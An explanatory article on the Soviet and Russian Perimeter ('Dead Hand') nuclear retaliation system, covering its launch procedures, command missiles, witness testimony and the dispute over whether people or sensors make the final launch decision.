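# What Russian officers and officials have disclosed about the Perimeter nuclear retaliation system

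## What Perimeter is and why it was built

Perimeter, usually called Dead Hand in the West, is a Soviet-built system for getting a nuclear launch order to surviving missiles after an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut their communications. Its best-known component is the command missile, which carries a radio transmitter in place of a warhead and broadcasts the order as it flies over the country. The Strategic Rocket Forces, the branch of the Soviet and later Russian armed forces that operates land-based intercontinental missiles, placed the system on combat duty in January 1985, and it is still in service.

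Moscow has not published a description of how Perimeter works. Most of the public record comes from retired officers, along with one declassified Communist Party memorandum, articles in the Russian press and a brief confirmation by the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces in 2011. These sources mostly agree on the hardware and the order of events, but they disagree on whether a person or a machine makes the final decision to launch.

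### Retaliation after a ride-out

During the 1960s the Soviet Union deployed its first intercontinental missiles without giving much thought to how it would command them under attack. The General Staff, the central command body of the armed forces, would have sent a launch order over the general military communication network, and planners assumed they would have time to do so in a crisis. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, traces the change in this approach to a dispute among missile design bureaus in the second half of the decade, nicknamed the "small civil war." (Pavel Podvig runs an independent research project on Russian nuclear forces.) Each bureau was promoting its own idea of how a nuclear war would go along with its own missiles. A high-level government commission studied the question and recommended ride-out retaliation, which means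 striking back only after enemy warheads have exploded. By the early 1970s this was the main plan.

The alternative, launch on warning, means firing as soon as radars or satellites detect incoming missiles. Soviet planners considered it and rejected it, partly because the Soviet Union had no radars stationed far forward and, at the time, no warning satellites. Its leaders could not count on even the few minutes of decision time that American leaders had. Another reason was that American missiles in the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos. Much of the force would probably survive an attack and could retaliate if someone could still order it to fire. The retaliation also did not have to be large. According to one Soviet document that Podvig cites, the military expected only about 15 percent of mobile launchers to survive, and expected those few to destroy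 80 targets in the United States.

Riding out an attack before retaliating protects well against false alarms, since nobody has to fire on a radar report alone. Podvig, relying on a 2002 interview with Gennady Khromov, a veteran of the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, writes that the leaders might even have left a single missile or nuclear detonation unanswered, taking it for an accident. But the explosions that confirm an attack may also kill the people authorized to respond to it. A missile too inaccurate to destroy a hardened silo could still destroy a ministry or a communications hub, which left the leaders in Moscow vulnerable. An attack meant to destroy the leadership and command posts before they can order retaliation is called a decapitating strike.

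Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, described the same worry in a *Komsomolskaya Pravda* newspaper article, which a blog on Russian defence summarises alongside its post *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*. In his account, a surprise attack with missiles of short flight time might keep the leaders from reaching their command post, or leave them there without working communications. One Soviet remedy was the nuclear “suitcase,” a portable terminal code-named Cheget, which came into use in 1983 and had to be simple enough for elderly men to operate under extreme stress. Perimeter, developed at the same time, was a backup in case the terminals failed or all three of the men who held them were dead.

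The American weapons that most alarmed Moscow in the 1980s, such as the Pershing II missiles that reached West Germany at the end of 1983, may have increased this fear, but they cannot have prompted the project, because the Soviet government had ordered it nine years earlier. The policy of ride-out retaliation is enough to explain the project, since a country committed to absorbing a first strike before retaliating needs a way to give orders afterwards.

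In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began moving towards launch from under attack, in which missiles are launched after the first enemy warheads explode but while others are still on their way. This required a large hardening programme so that a missile could take off even after a warhead had hit the neighbouring silo. Russia's written doctrine now goes further. Under the 2020 version, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on reliable data that ballistic missiles are flying towards it or its allies, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects, reasonably, that the wording may serve to keep an attacker guessing and that the basic procedures remain the Soviet ones, since the geography has not changed.

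### From the alarm to the launch

In peacetime the Soviet system could not physically carry out a launch order, so a nuclear response required two commands, one to enable the system and one to order the launch. Podvig reconstructs this sequence largely from a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet command systems.

The early-warning network first raises an alarm, graded for example as "a single target," "a group of targets" or "a massive launch." Officers at one or two lower command centres may have to confirm it before it reaches the General Staff, though the gravest alarms may go up automatically and be checked afterwards. The duty officer at the General Staff's command centre then calls the leadership over a dedicated secure network, Kavkaz. The call probably has to include the president (in Soviet times the General Secretary of the Communist Party), the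 defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig acknowledges that there is no reliable information on exactly who must take part, but he thinks the General Secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone.

If the people on the call agree, they use their Cheget terminals to send the preliminary command. This is the leadership's advance authorisation. It enables a launch order to be sent but launches nothing itself, and for that reason the threshold for issuing it is not especially high. Leaders who face an ambiguous alarm can send it and wait. (Yarynich divided the same step into a “permission” and a “direct command,” so accounts by different authors do not always match term for term.)

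The General Staff next looks for confirmation of the attack, normally by detecting nuclear explosions on the country's territory. If there are explosions and the leaders are alive and in contact, they again decide whether to issue the launch order, the coded command that makes missiles fire. Up to this point, the system does not need anything like a Dead Hand.

The other branch applies when contact with Moscow is lost. The preliminary command also authorises at least one reserve command post, a protected or airborne post that can stand in for the central one, to issue the launch order itself. It may do so only after confirming nuclear explosions and establishing that both the leadership and the central command post of the General Staff are gone. All these conditions must hold because a lost connection might be a technical fault, and if the leadership survives the explosions, the decision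 remains theirs.

Yarynich set out the conditions as a series of if/then tests, which *Удар возмездия* (2026), an article in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, quotes at length. By his account, the system stays half dormant until a senior official switches it on in a crisis. It then monitors a network of seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. If these indicate a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, it checks whether any link to the General Staff survives. If one does, and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system switches itself off, on the assumption that someone in authority is still alive. If no link survives, authority to launch passes at once to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

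The accounts disagree about how much choice the duty crew then has, but the crew's location is now better known. *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), by the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch, identifies Object 1335, a deep command bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen in the northern Urals, as the place the order would be sent from. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, counts it as only one of many reserve command posts, some of them on aircraft.

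After a post issues the launch order, surviving cables and radio links may carry it. If they cannot, one or more command missiles take off and broadcast the order in flight to the silos, bypassing every level of command in between. Later versions could also reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers.

The last step involves no people. A silo missile that receives the order from a command missile fires automatically, whereas in an ordinary launch the crew would see the order on their panels, turn their keys and press their buttons. So even if officers in the bunker make the decision, the silo crews have no opportunity to refuse. In a 2018 interview, which *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* covers in translation, Viktor Yesin, a former chief of the main staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that by the time Perimeter is at work Russia will have few means left and can launch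 only what survived the first strike.

### One name for two things

Writers use the name Perimeter in two ways, and much of the public argument comes from confusing them. In the narrow sense, Perimeter is a radio link that uses missiles. Podvig has used the name this way for twenty years, and The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) quotes him calling it “just a communication system that uses rockets.” In this usage, the sensors, the bunkers and the rules for acting without Moscow belong to the wider nuclear command system, and Perimeter is one of several channels serving it.

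In the broad sense, which the Russian press tends to use, Perimeter is the whole arrangement for retaliating without a new order from the leadership. *РФ модернизировала советский ядерный контур "Периметр"* (2026), an article in the history magazine Rodina, describes a separate control circuit for the nuclear forces that runs in parallel with the normal one and guarantees a retaliatory strike.

The popular name, Dead Hand, is also used inconsistently. Podvig uses it for the general approach, of which Perimeter is one part. Timoshenko used Perimeter for the whole system and Dead Hand for a component that linked the sensors to the command missiles. Two people can therefore disagree about whether "Perimeter" is automatic and both be right, because they may be using the name for different things. A radio link does not assess or decide anything. Whether the equipment in the command posts does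 is a separate question.

Two Russian adjectives are similarly easy to confuse. In automated mode (*avtomatizirovanny*), machines collect and process the data, and a person takes the final step. In automatic mode (*avtomatichesky*), the system, once switched on, takes the final step itself when set conditions are met.

English writers often treat "automated" and "automatic" as synonyms. Even Podvig, at one point in his 2026 post, writes "automated" for a mode that needs no further human input after the preliminary command. Rodina's Russian text calls Perimeter *avtomatizirovannaya* ("automated"), which on a strict reading leaves the last step to a person, though a magazine writer may not have chosen the word that carefully. Both terms refer to the decision to issue the launch order, not to the silos, which fire without their crews in either mode.

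Soviet designers considered an automatic version of Perimeter, according to The Insider's summary of *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a reference book that Podvig edited. The leadership would have activated the system in advance, and the command missiles would then have taken off by themselves unless an order to stop arrived within a set period. After activation, a broken link to Moscow, whatever its cause, would have been enough to start a nuclear war. The designers gave up the idea because of the risk that nobody would be able to halt the process once it had begun. In the version that entered service, according to the same book, a command missile takes off only when a person at the central post or a reserve post orders it to.

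### The command missiles

The United States also had a system for broadcasting orders from a rocket. From the 1960s it kept transmitters on a few of its Minuteman missiles, under the name Emergency Rocket Communications System. Rodina reports that the Soviet project formally began on 30 August 1974, when a government decree assigned it to the Yuzhnoye design bureau in Dnipropetrovsk, now the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The bureau adapted one of its own intercontinental missiles to make the 15A11, which sat in a silo and carried a radio head, the 15B99, in place of warheads.

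Most of the engineering effort went into making sure the equipment would work during a nuclear war. *System “Perimeter”*, an article on the military-technology website Military Review, lists ground trials at a physics institute in Kharkov, at the Novaya Zemlya nuclear test site and in the weapons laboratories at Arzamas. The control system kept working under nuclear effects stronger than the military had specified. Timoshenko dates the testing to 1979–1982, which agrees with Military Review's date of March 1982 for the end of work on the command missile.

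The most important test took place in November 1984. Military Review reports that engineers launched a 15A11 and that, once its radio head had entered the unpowered part of its flight, the command went out to launch an R-36M, a heavy intercontinental missile. An American account partly supports this. The nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair wrote in the *New York Times* in 1993 that US intelligence had tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart in 1984, and that the launches were a rehearsal of the doomsday scheme. Parlamentskaya Gazeta, which retells his article, notes that he named no sources. The year and the pair of launches are therefore fairly secure, but the month comes from Military Review.

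The test demonstrated the end of the chain, in which a missile in flight can launch another missile on the ground. Neither account shows that sensors, rather than engineers, started the sequence, so the test cannot establish whether the Soviet Union had built an automatic trigger.

Rodina and Military Review agree that Perimeter went on combat duty in January 1985. It later took part in periodic command exercises. A report by the Russian agency Interfax-AVN, translated in *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, describes the command missiles as part of a larger scheme called Link, whose other main element was aircraft. In a crisis, Il-86 airborne command posts would have carried the supreme commander, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and would have transmitted launch orders through an 8-kilometre trailing antenna. Il-76 relay aircraft would have passed the orders on to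 distant regions and to submarines of the Northern and Pacific Fleets.

Like any silo missile, the 15A11 had a fixed location that the enemy could find, and its concrete silo gave it only limited protection. The Soviet Union therefore added a mobile command missile, Gorn ("bugle"), which it deployed with the SS-20 medium-range missiles on transporters that could keep moving. A later mobile type, Sirena, used the Topol, a road-mobile intercontinental missile.

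## From Soviet secrecy to the first accounts of an automatic launch, to 1993

The Soviet Union designed, tested and deployed Perimeter in secret. The public first learned of it on 8 October 1993, when the *New York Times* printed an article by Bruce Blair, a nuclear specialist at the Brookings Institution. By then four Soviet insiders had already told an American interviewer about a scheme in which sensors would start the launch. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon by the contractor BDM, collected their testimony but did not become widely available until 2009. Two said that the automatic trigger was in service, and the other two said that the military had rejected it.

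### What officials said before 1993

Soviet officials talked freely about retaliation but did not explain how an order would reach the missiles if Moscow were destroyed. Colonel General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine from 1984 to 1990, recalled that everyone from the defence minister down threatened to answer even a single American nuclear weapon with the full Soviet force. He told Hines and colleagues that this was propaganda, and that in a real attack the leaders would have met to decide what to do.

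They had good reason to keep quiet about it, because the ordinary communication channels were weak. Hines's (1995) doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, which draws on the same interviews, reports that Aleksei Kalashnikov, a former head of the Strategic Rocket Forces' science and technology committee, complained that a single military cable connected Moscow with the Far East. Kalashnikov calculated that after a full-scale attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles, while the Rocket Forces' institute estimated 10 percent. He sent the findings to the General Staff, which made some improvements, but in 1993 he still thought them insufficient.

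Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who was chief of the General Staff when Perimeter went on combat duty, discussed related issues in February 1991. According to notes published by Hines and colleagues, he said that a decision to strike would take so long that the Soviet Union would be left with a "responsive strike." Perimeter was meant to solve that problem. He also said the General Staff had gained firm central control over nuclear weapons by the mid-1970s to prevent unauthorised use. Hines does not report him mentioning a way to launch without that control. Akhromeev died later that year.

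No official denial or refusal to comment from this period has come to light. This proves little, because officials had no published claim to deny until Blair's article appeared. The nearest thing to a denial came from Danilevich and a missile engineer, Viktor Surikov, who both said in research interviews that the Soviet Union had rejected an automatic trigger. But they had left their Soviet posts and were speaking for themselves. Neither denied that the command missiles existed, and Danilevich described them in the same conversation.

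The secrecy may be weak evidence that the system had no automatic trigger. A device that retaliates without human orders deters only an enemy who knows about it, whereas a backup radio link is useful even if nobody has heard of it. When his interviewer raised deterrence, Danilevich agreed that the Americans had to believe retaliation was inevitable. He said the official threats, early-warning network, hardened silos and mobile missiles were supposed to convince them, but did not list the Dead Hand. The evidence is weak because the Soviet military hid many things that might have deterred an attack.

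### Four insiders and one interviewer

Hines, a former US Army officer trained as a Soviet specialist, questioned all four men. Many Soviet subjects disliked tape recorders, so only some of the records are transcripts. Others come from notes, and a few are summaries the interviewer wrote from memory. The researchers tried to interview people alone but sometimes had to let intermediaries sit in. Two of these intermediaries, Surikov and the party official Vitalii Kataev, are also witnesses on the Dead Hand. They arranged several of the interviews and helped Hines judge how much weight to give each one.

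| Witness | Post | Interview | Was an automatic trigger in service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Col. Gen. Varfolomei Korobushin | First deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces for ten years, in charge of control systems | 10 December 1992, in Russian, record from notes | Yes |
| Col. Gen. Andrian Danilevich | Adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff, 1984–1990 | 14 December 1992, in Russian, record from tape | No, too dangerous |
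| Vitalii Kataev | Senior adviser in the Communist Party's defence industry department | 23 June 1993 | Yes |
| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of the missile industry's main research institute, 1976–1992 | 11 September 1993, in Russian, record from notes | No, designed but rejected |

Korobushin was the first of the four to speak and the most categorical. When the interviewer asked about Presidential Directive 59, a Carter-era order that reflected a plan to target the Soviet leadership, he replied that the plan would have been futile. He said Russia had a system that "would automatically launch all missiles remaining in our arsenal" even if every command centre were destroyed and every leader killed. A combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure (the excess air pressure of a blast wave) would trigger the system, which would launch several command missiles without anyone pushing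 a button. Asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin answered that the system was not on and that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis.

His testimony carries weight because few people can have known more about how the Rocket Forces controlled their missiles. But the record of it is poor. Korobushin had retired, the conversation lasted about an hour, and one of Hines's colleagues wrote it up in English from notes, so it is impossible to tell whether he used the Russian word for "automatic" or the one for "automated." Hines recalls that Korobushin disclosed the system "somewhat spontaneously and with anger." If he wanted to persuade an American that killing the Soviet leadership would have achieved nothing, he had a motive to make the retaliation sound as certain as possible.

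His remark about the button may refer only to silo crews, whom any command missile bypasses. His statement that the sensors themselves would launch the command missiles is harder to interpret as anything but an automatic launch. It also seems inconsistent with the rest of his account. He also said that the forces had spent billions of roubles preparing for only one kind of strike, a launch before the American warheads landed, and that Moscow could send the order to every launch site in 13 seconds. He did not explain how a system for retaliating after everyone was dead fitted into that plan.

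Kataev joined the conversation, which took place in his office. After Korobushin mentioned activation in a crisis, Kataev remarked that party officials had regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and had kept somebody on duty every night. He did not say that anyone had switched the system on. Six months later he gave a fuller description, which Hines paraphrases. The central control system could send up a command missile if the leaders had decided to launch but had no time for the normal procedure. Alternatively, a leader could "unblock" the central lock that prevented firing. Automatic triggers at each command missile would then take over and launch it when their sensors registered the light, seismic shock, radiation or change in air density caused by a nuclear explosion. Each command missile would pass the order to its own cluster of intercontinental missiles. Kataev stressed that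 the leaders would remove the lock only under an extreme threat, expecting to be dead when the missiles fired.

Kataev's description is precise, but his dates are wrong. He said that design work began in the mid-1960s and that the Dead Hand was operational by the late 1970s. The government ordered the command missile only in 1974, and it went on duty in 1985. Hines followed Kataev in dating the command missiles to the mid-to-late 1970s, several years too early. Kataev dealt with weapons programmes from a party office and did not operate the weapons. If he was wrong about when the hardware entered service, he may also have mistaken a planned system for a working one.

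Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed the trigger. Seismic, light and radiation sensors would have launched the command missiles if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. He presented the design to Yuri Mozzhorin, his institute's director, and to Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary responsible for the military industry, and both approved it. Akhromeev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and it "was never realized."

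Surikov knew the design at first hand, and he had nothing obvious to gain by reporting that the military had turned down his own work. If Akhromeev made the decision as chief of the General Staff, as the interviewer assumed, it cannot have come before September 1984. That is consistent with the party memorandum of 1985 which, according to Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, shows that the leadership had not adopted a proposal for fully automatic retaliation. (Mikhail Khodorkovsky is a former oil magnate and a prominent opponent of the Russian government.)

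Surikov's account has a gap, however, because his institute was a research centre and others developed Perimeter. *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* reports that the retired colonel Timoshenko names a design bureau at the Leningrad Polytechnic Institute as the developer. Akhromeev could have rejected the trigger from Surikov's institute while another team built a different one, although Surikov mentioned no such rival. Mozzhorin, who could have checked the story, also gave interviews for the study, but Hines cites nothing from him on the trigger.

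Danilevich spoke on tape, which the researchers considered the best form of record. He said the military first worked on preventing unauthorised launches and then turned to "the opposite question" of how to guarantee that an authorised launch would go through. They duplicated the telephone and radio channels and later built the command missiles. One of these missiles would launch only after seismic readings showed that a massive strike had landed. Taken alone, this suggests an automatic trigger, but when the interviewer pointed out that somebody had to push a button in the American equivalent, Danilevich agreed and said that the missile then transmitted the signal automatically. It is unclear whether he was agreeing about the American system or about both.

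Danilevich was clearer about full automation. He said the idea had existed but could have caused an accidental nuclear war, so "this idea was rejected and it was not developed in practice." He had earlier recalled that flocks of geese could produce false warnings. When the interviewer suggested that an on-off switch might make the device acceptable, Danilevich answered that the country had instead relied on weapons that were almost impossible to destroy, such as mobile and submarine missiles, and on several command centres that could each send the order.

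### Weighing the four

Of the four, Danilevich was the closest to the decision, since he worked for Akhromeev in the years when Akhromeev would have made it. He was a specialist in doctrine, though, and may have wanted the General Staff to appear prudent. Korobushin was closer to the equipment, but he seems to have been wrong about at least one matter of General Staff planning. He insisted that nobody had ever studied limited nuclear strikes, even in theory. Danilevich later described specific options, including one that sent six missiles to Europe and two to the United States, and said that planners normally did not involve the Rocket Forces. Someone in charge of control systems could easily miss a discussion of strategy, but he is much less likely to have been mistaken about what launched the missiles in his own silos.

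The most awkward contradiction is that, if Surikov was right, Korobushin advised against the trigger he later described as being in place. He may have opposed Surikov's version while knowing that another had gone ahead, or he may have presented a rejected design as a working one in the heat of the argument. He may instead have described a real system with sensors but left out the duty crew who would act on the readings. This last explanation would reconcile the most testimony, but no document from the time confirms it.

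Kataev and Surikov contradicted each other on the central point, which suggests that the witnesses had not agreed on a story, although the two men worked at the same institute in the 1990s and both helped to arrange the interviews. The more serious problem with the testimony is that only Surikov claimed to have worked on the trigger, and he said that it had never entered service.

All four accounts involve sensors, and the lists overlap. Korobushin named light, radioactivity and overpressure. Kataev and Surikov named light, seismic shock and radiation, while Danilevich mentioned only seismic readings. This agreement makes it very likely that Soviet engineers worked on automatic detection of a nuclear attack, but it doesn't show whether the sensors could fire a missile without a person.

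Hines concluded that Surikov's institute had probably taken the trigger beyond basic research to a design and possibly to a prototype, but that it was "not clear" whether the system had ever been fully deployed and activated. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), who published the BDM study for the National Security Archive, a document collection in Washington, write in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that "several" interviewees said it was deployed, but Hines cites evidence of only two. The testimony as a whole leans somewhat against deployment, since Danilevich's statement is on tape and Surikov spoke about his own design, while Korobushin's claim rests on notes and Kataev's on a faulty chronology.

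### Blair's "doomsday machine"

All four men spoke before Blair's article came out, so it cannot have influenced what they said. Blair had served as a launch officer for American Minuteman missiles and had worked at the Pentagon. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), he wrote that his account came from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and that American officials had corroborated key details. Khodorkovsky identifies Blair's unnamed source as the retired colonel Valery Yarynich, who later made clear that people in a protected command post make the final decision.

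According to Blair, the General Staff would begin in a crisis by sending a "fail deadly" message from its war room in Moscow to a radio bunker about 40 miles to the south. The message contained part of the unlock codes that kept lower commanders from launching on their own, and once the bunker had this part, it could act independently. Its equipment monitored for a break in communications with the General Staff and for nuclear explosions nearby. If it detected both, it assembled a launch order with codes and sent it through a buried low-frequency antenna to sites up to 600 miles away. Command missiles there recorded the order and launched automatically. During a flight of about half an hour, they would transmit the order to missiles in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

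However, Blair also wrote that a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures," while the rest of the apparatus was "totally automated." He did not explain what the procedures were, although the dispute over automatic launch depends on them. If the order could not leave the bunker until the team had completed them, the team could have prevented a launch by doing nothing, whatever its instructions were. If the procedures only kept the equipment running, the launch decision would have been automatic.

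Blair's system also differs from the one Kataev described. In Kataev's account, the triggers were at the individual command missiles, while in Blair's, the detection equipment was in a single bunker that sent orders to distant missiles. Blair's system could act only after losing contact with the General Staff, and Surikov's design likewise depended on the leaders being dead or out of contact. Neither Korobushin nor Kataev is on record as mentioning such a check. Without one, a single nuclear explosion after activation could have set off the entire arsenal, even if the leaders were alive and wanted to hold back.

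Blair's main physical evidence was the 1984 test, which he dated to 13 November. Military Review gives the same month but different details. It says a silo-based 15A11 launched the heavy R-36M, known in the West as the SS-18. In Blair's version, the command missile was an SS-20 fired from the Kapustin Yar test site in southern Russia, which relayed the order to an SS-18 in Kazakhstan. Either the two accounts describe different tests or one of them names the wrong missile. Blair says that the General Staff began the exercise from a simulated war room in Leningrad, and that a radio station near Moscow then sent the order to the SS-20. He does not say that any sensor took part.

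He was also making a political argument that both countries should take their missiles off alert, and the danger of an accidental doomsday was a powerful reason to do so. He wrote that the United States had also faced this problem, and had dealt with it by authorizing military commanders in advance to retaliate if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and he presumed they were still in effect. The conditions were much like those in the Soviet scheme, but in the American version a commander would clearly be the one to act.

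### The reaction in Washington and Moscow

The *Times* ran the article with a news report by William Broad, which the Roanoke Times (1993), a Virginia newspaper, reprinted in shortened form. Some American intelligence officials doubted the claim, saying the available evidence did not support it. Other analysts considered such a system unlikely but possible. Robert Gates, who had been CIA director until early that year, said his instinct was that the Russians "wouldn't do that," but that earlier surprises about their military called for caution in ruling it out.

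Stephen Meyer, an expert on the Russian military at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had advised the CIA, found the report "quite credible." He said that many of the pieces had been known for some time and that Blair had linked them. He also said that Blair was very cautious and demanded more evidence than many people in the intelligence community did. Some experts suspected that officials were playing the story down to hide an intelligence failure. None of these people claimed to have seen the system or to have spoken to anyone who had worked on it. They were judging Blair's reliability and what the Russians might plausibly have done, so their comments did not independently confirm the report.

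Press coverage quickly dropped the little uncertainty Blair had left in his account. Cornwell (1993), in *Nuclear threat from beyond the grave*, a report in the British newspaper *The Independent*, concluded that if Blair was right, no one in Russia could reverse a sensor's mistake, and compared the system to the one in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. His report does not mention the small team in the bunker. The story was more alarming because President Boris Yeltsin had used tanks against the parliament building in Moscow only days earlier.

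Cornwell reported that the Pentagon had no comment, the only official refusal to comment in the coverage. He mentions no response from Moscow, and no Russian confirmation or denial from those weeks has surfaced. Years later, Timoshenko wrote in *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that the Americans had learned of Perimeter in 1993 from one of its developers, and he misdated the *New York Times* report to 3 October. The summary of his article in *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* records no official Russian reaction to the disclosure.

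## Yarynich's account: officers in a bunker take the last decision

Blair mentioned a small team in the bunker but did not explain its duties. On 1 February 1994 the *New York Times* printed a reply to him by Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Perimeter, under the title "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch." (One later bibliography wrongly dates the reply to February 1993, eight months before Blair published.) Until his death in 2012, Yarynich said that the safety catch was a crew of officers in a deep bunker, and that no missile would be launched without them. He returned to the subject in a 2003 book, *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation*, and in talks with two American journalists, Nicholas Thompson of *Wired* magazine and David Hoffman of the *Washington Post*, who both published in 2009.

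Yarynich's account is the best evidence that people make the final decision. He claimed to have helped build the system that entered service, which no earlier witness had claimed.

Yarynich was also Blair's source, as Hoffman confirms in an obituary essay in West Hawaii Today (2012), a local American newspaper. Blair's article and the reply to it therefore count as one source. Both men described the same bunker, but Blair stressed its equipment and Yarynich stressed its crew.

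### A missile officer's career and motives

Yarynich served in the first Soviet division of intercontinental missiles, based north of Kirov, and was on duty when Soviet forces went on alert during the Cuban missile crisis. In November 1983, Hoffman writes, he spent ten days in a waterlogged tunnel inside a mountain in the Urals while construction crews blasted the rock around him. He showed that a radio signal could get out through the mountain. The site was Grot, the bunker that would send a Perimeter launch order, according to Danwatch.

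The next year he took on Perimeter, which Hoffman calls a troubled, "partially automatic" system, and got it working in time to enter service in January 1985. He also visited its spherical concrete bunkers. He then moved to a research institute of the General Staff, where he concluded from computer models that the command system was both the most vulnerable and the most important part of the nuclear forces. He retired in 1992 after 30 years in the Strategic Rocket Forces, according to *Russian Nuclear Missile Man to Speak in Sydney*, a press notice from the Australian campaign group People for Nuclear Disarmament.

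Yarynich therefore knew the equipment and the places where the crews sat. He is not known to have served on a crew or written its orders, so he is a better witness to what the equipment could do than to what those orders required.

Yarynich spoke out because he thought secrecy defeated deterrence and because he feared that missiles on high alert would one day lead to a mistaken launch. He told Hoffman that keeping the Dead Hand hidden was "utter stupidity." He hoped that the United States and Russia would share what they knew about command and control, which would let them manage with far fewer warheads. Neither government took up the idea. Blair's organisation, the Center for Defense Information in Washington, published Yarynich's 2003 book, and no Moscow publisher did.

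Yarynich devoted much of his later work to the campaign to take missiles off alert. John Hallam, who organised a speaking tour of Australia for him in August 2012, describes this work in People for Nuclear Disarmament's *Salute to Colonel Valery Yarynich* (2012). Yarynich had a leading part in "One Hundred Nuclear Wars," a *Foreign Affairs* article that used 100 simulated wars to answer the common objection that if both countries stood their missiles down, a crisis would set off a dangerous race to put them back on alert. Hallam's claim that the simulations proved the critics wrong is too strong, because simulations of this kind depend heavily on their assumptions and he was a fellow campaigner.

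Yarynich's campaigning could have biased his account of Perimeter, but probably not toward making the system sound safer. Blair, who was campaigning for the same thing, found an alarming version of the system more useful. A colonel who wanted only to frighten people about high alert would not have kept insisting on the safety catch. Pride in his work is a more plausible source of bias. He called Perimeter "very, very nice" when he met Thompson in a Washington restaurant in March 2009.

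Yarynich also seems to have believed that talking was dangerous. Thompson describes him whispering and glancing over his shoulder, and mentions a Soviet official who died in a mysterious fall down a staircase after discussing the system with Americans. Thompson neither names the official nor offers evidence of foul play. Still, if Yarynich thought he was taking a risk, he had little reason to invent a reassuring story about his country's weapons.

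### What the duty crew would have in front of it

The fullest version of Yarynich's account is in Thompson's (2009) *Wired* article, *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. It contains the same chain of if/then tests that the Russian parliament's newspaper attributed to Yarynich in 2026, including the wait of 15 minutes to an hour. Thompson describes the tests in his own words, so the newspaper was probably repeating an American journalist's paraphrase, and its report does not count as a separate Russian confirmation.

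In this version the equipment does the checking and then passes authority to whoever is in the bunker. Thompson writes that this might be a senior minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old officer just out of a military academy. A minister's presence would make a considerable difference, because a member of the government could weigh the political situation as well as the readings. It is unclear whether the rules ever provided for a minister to be there.

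A passage on Daily Kos (2009), an American political website, describes three or four officers in a concrete globe deep under a small town outside Moscow, which matches the spherical bunkers Yarynich visited. Their checklist has much the same conditions (the system is on, Moscow is silent, and the sensors show nuclear strikes). If all three hold, the officers are "empowered to launch."

The two versions agree on the conditions but differ on who judges them. If the equipment runs the tests and then hands over authority, the officers can only accept or doubt the result. If the officers go through the list themselves, they can notice an odd seismic reading or try another radio channel before deciding that Moscow has been destroyed. Thompson's version deserves more weight because it came from his conversations with Yarynich, while the website is a second-hand source. But both may be true of different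 stages. The equipment could collect the readings and show them on a panel, and the officers could then compare the panel with their list. Engineers would ordinarily call this arrangement automated rather than automatic.

Under either version, the crew could not see the attack and would have no contact with anyone outside who might explain it. *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, The Independent's review of Hoffman's book, quotes his remark that there would be "no negotiating." The officers could establish that nuclear weapons had gone off and that Moscow did not answer, but not how large the attack was, whether it had ended, or whether a surviving leader was trying to arrange a ceasefire.

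The bunker's location is less certain than its purpose. The town outside Moscow fits Blair's account of a radio bunker, while Danwatch's site is in the Urals, some 1,500 kilometres away. Both accounts could be right, because Hoffman writes of more than one bunker, Podvig counts many reserve command posts, and Grot was still under construction when Yarynich tested his radio there.

### Whether the crew may refuse

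Yarynich told Thompson that if there are explosions and all communications are broken, "then the people in this facility can—I would like to underline can—launch." He also said that before 1985 Soviet designers had produced several systems that would have retaliated without human involvement, and that the high command had rejected them all.

The word "can" has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, nothing launches unless somebody in the bunker acts, so an officer who does nothing prevents the launch from that post. On the stronger reading, the officers are permitted but not required to launch, so one who held back would not be disobeying orders. Yarynich's emphasis suggests he meant the stronger reading. Hoffman's essay in West Hawaii Today supports this, since he writes that the officers might one day decide "whether to launch." But according to the review in The Independent,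 the officers "would press the button" under certain conditions, which sounds more like a task than a choice. The crew's written orders would settle the question, but nobody has published them.

Thompson suggested to Yarynich that any officer in the bunker would launch. The officer would have just seen evidence that the enemy had destroyed his country and everyone he knew, and he would have a checklist, which soldiers are trained to follow. Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

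That answer is good evidence that Yarynich thought of the last step as a real decision, since a career officer would have had a ready reply if the orders had required a launch. But we can infer little from it about how a crew would behave. Yarynich was 72, had come to doubt the weapons he had worked on, and was sitting in a restaurant. The officers in a bunker would be younger, and their commanders would presumably choose and train them for reliability.

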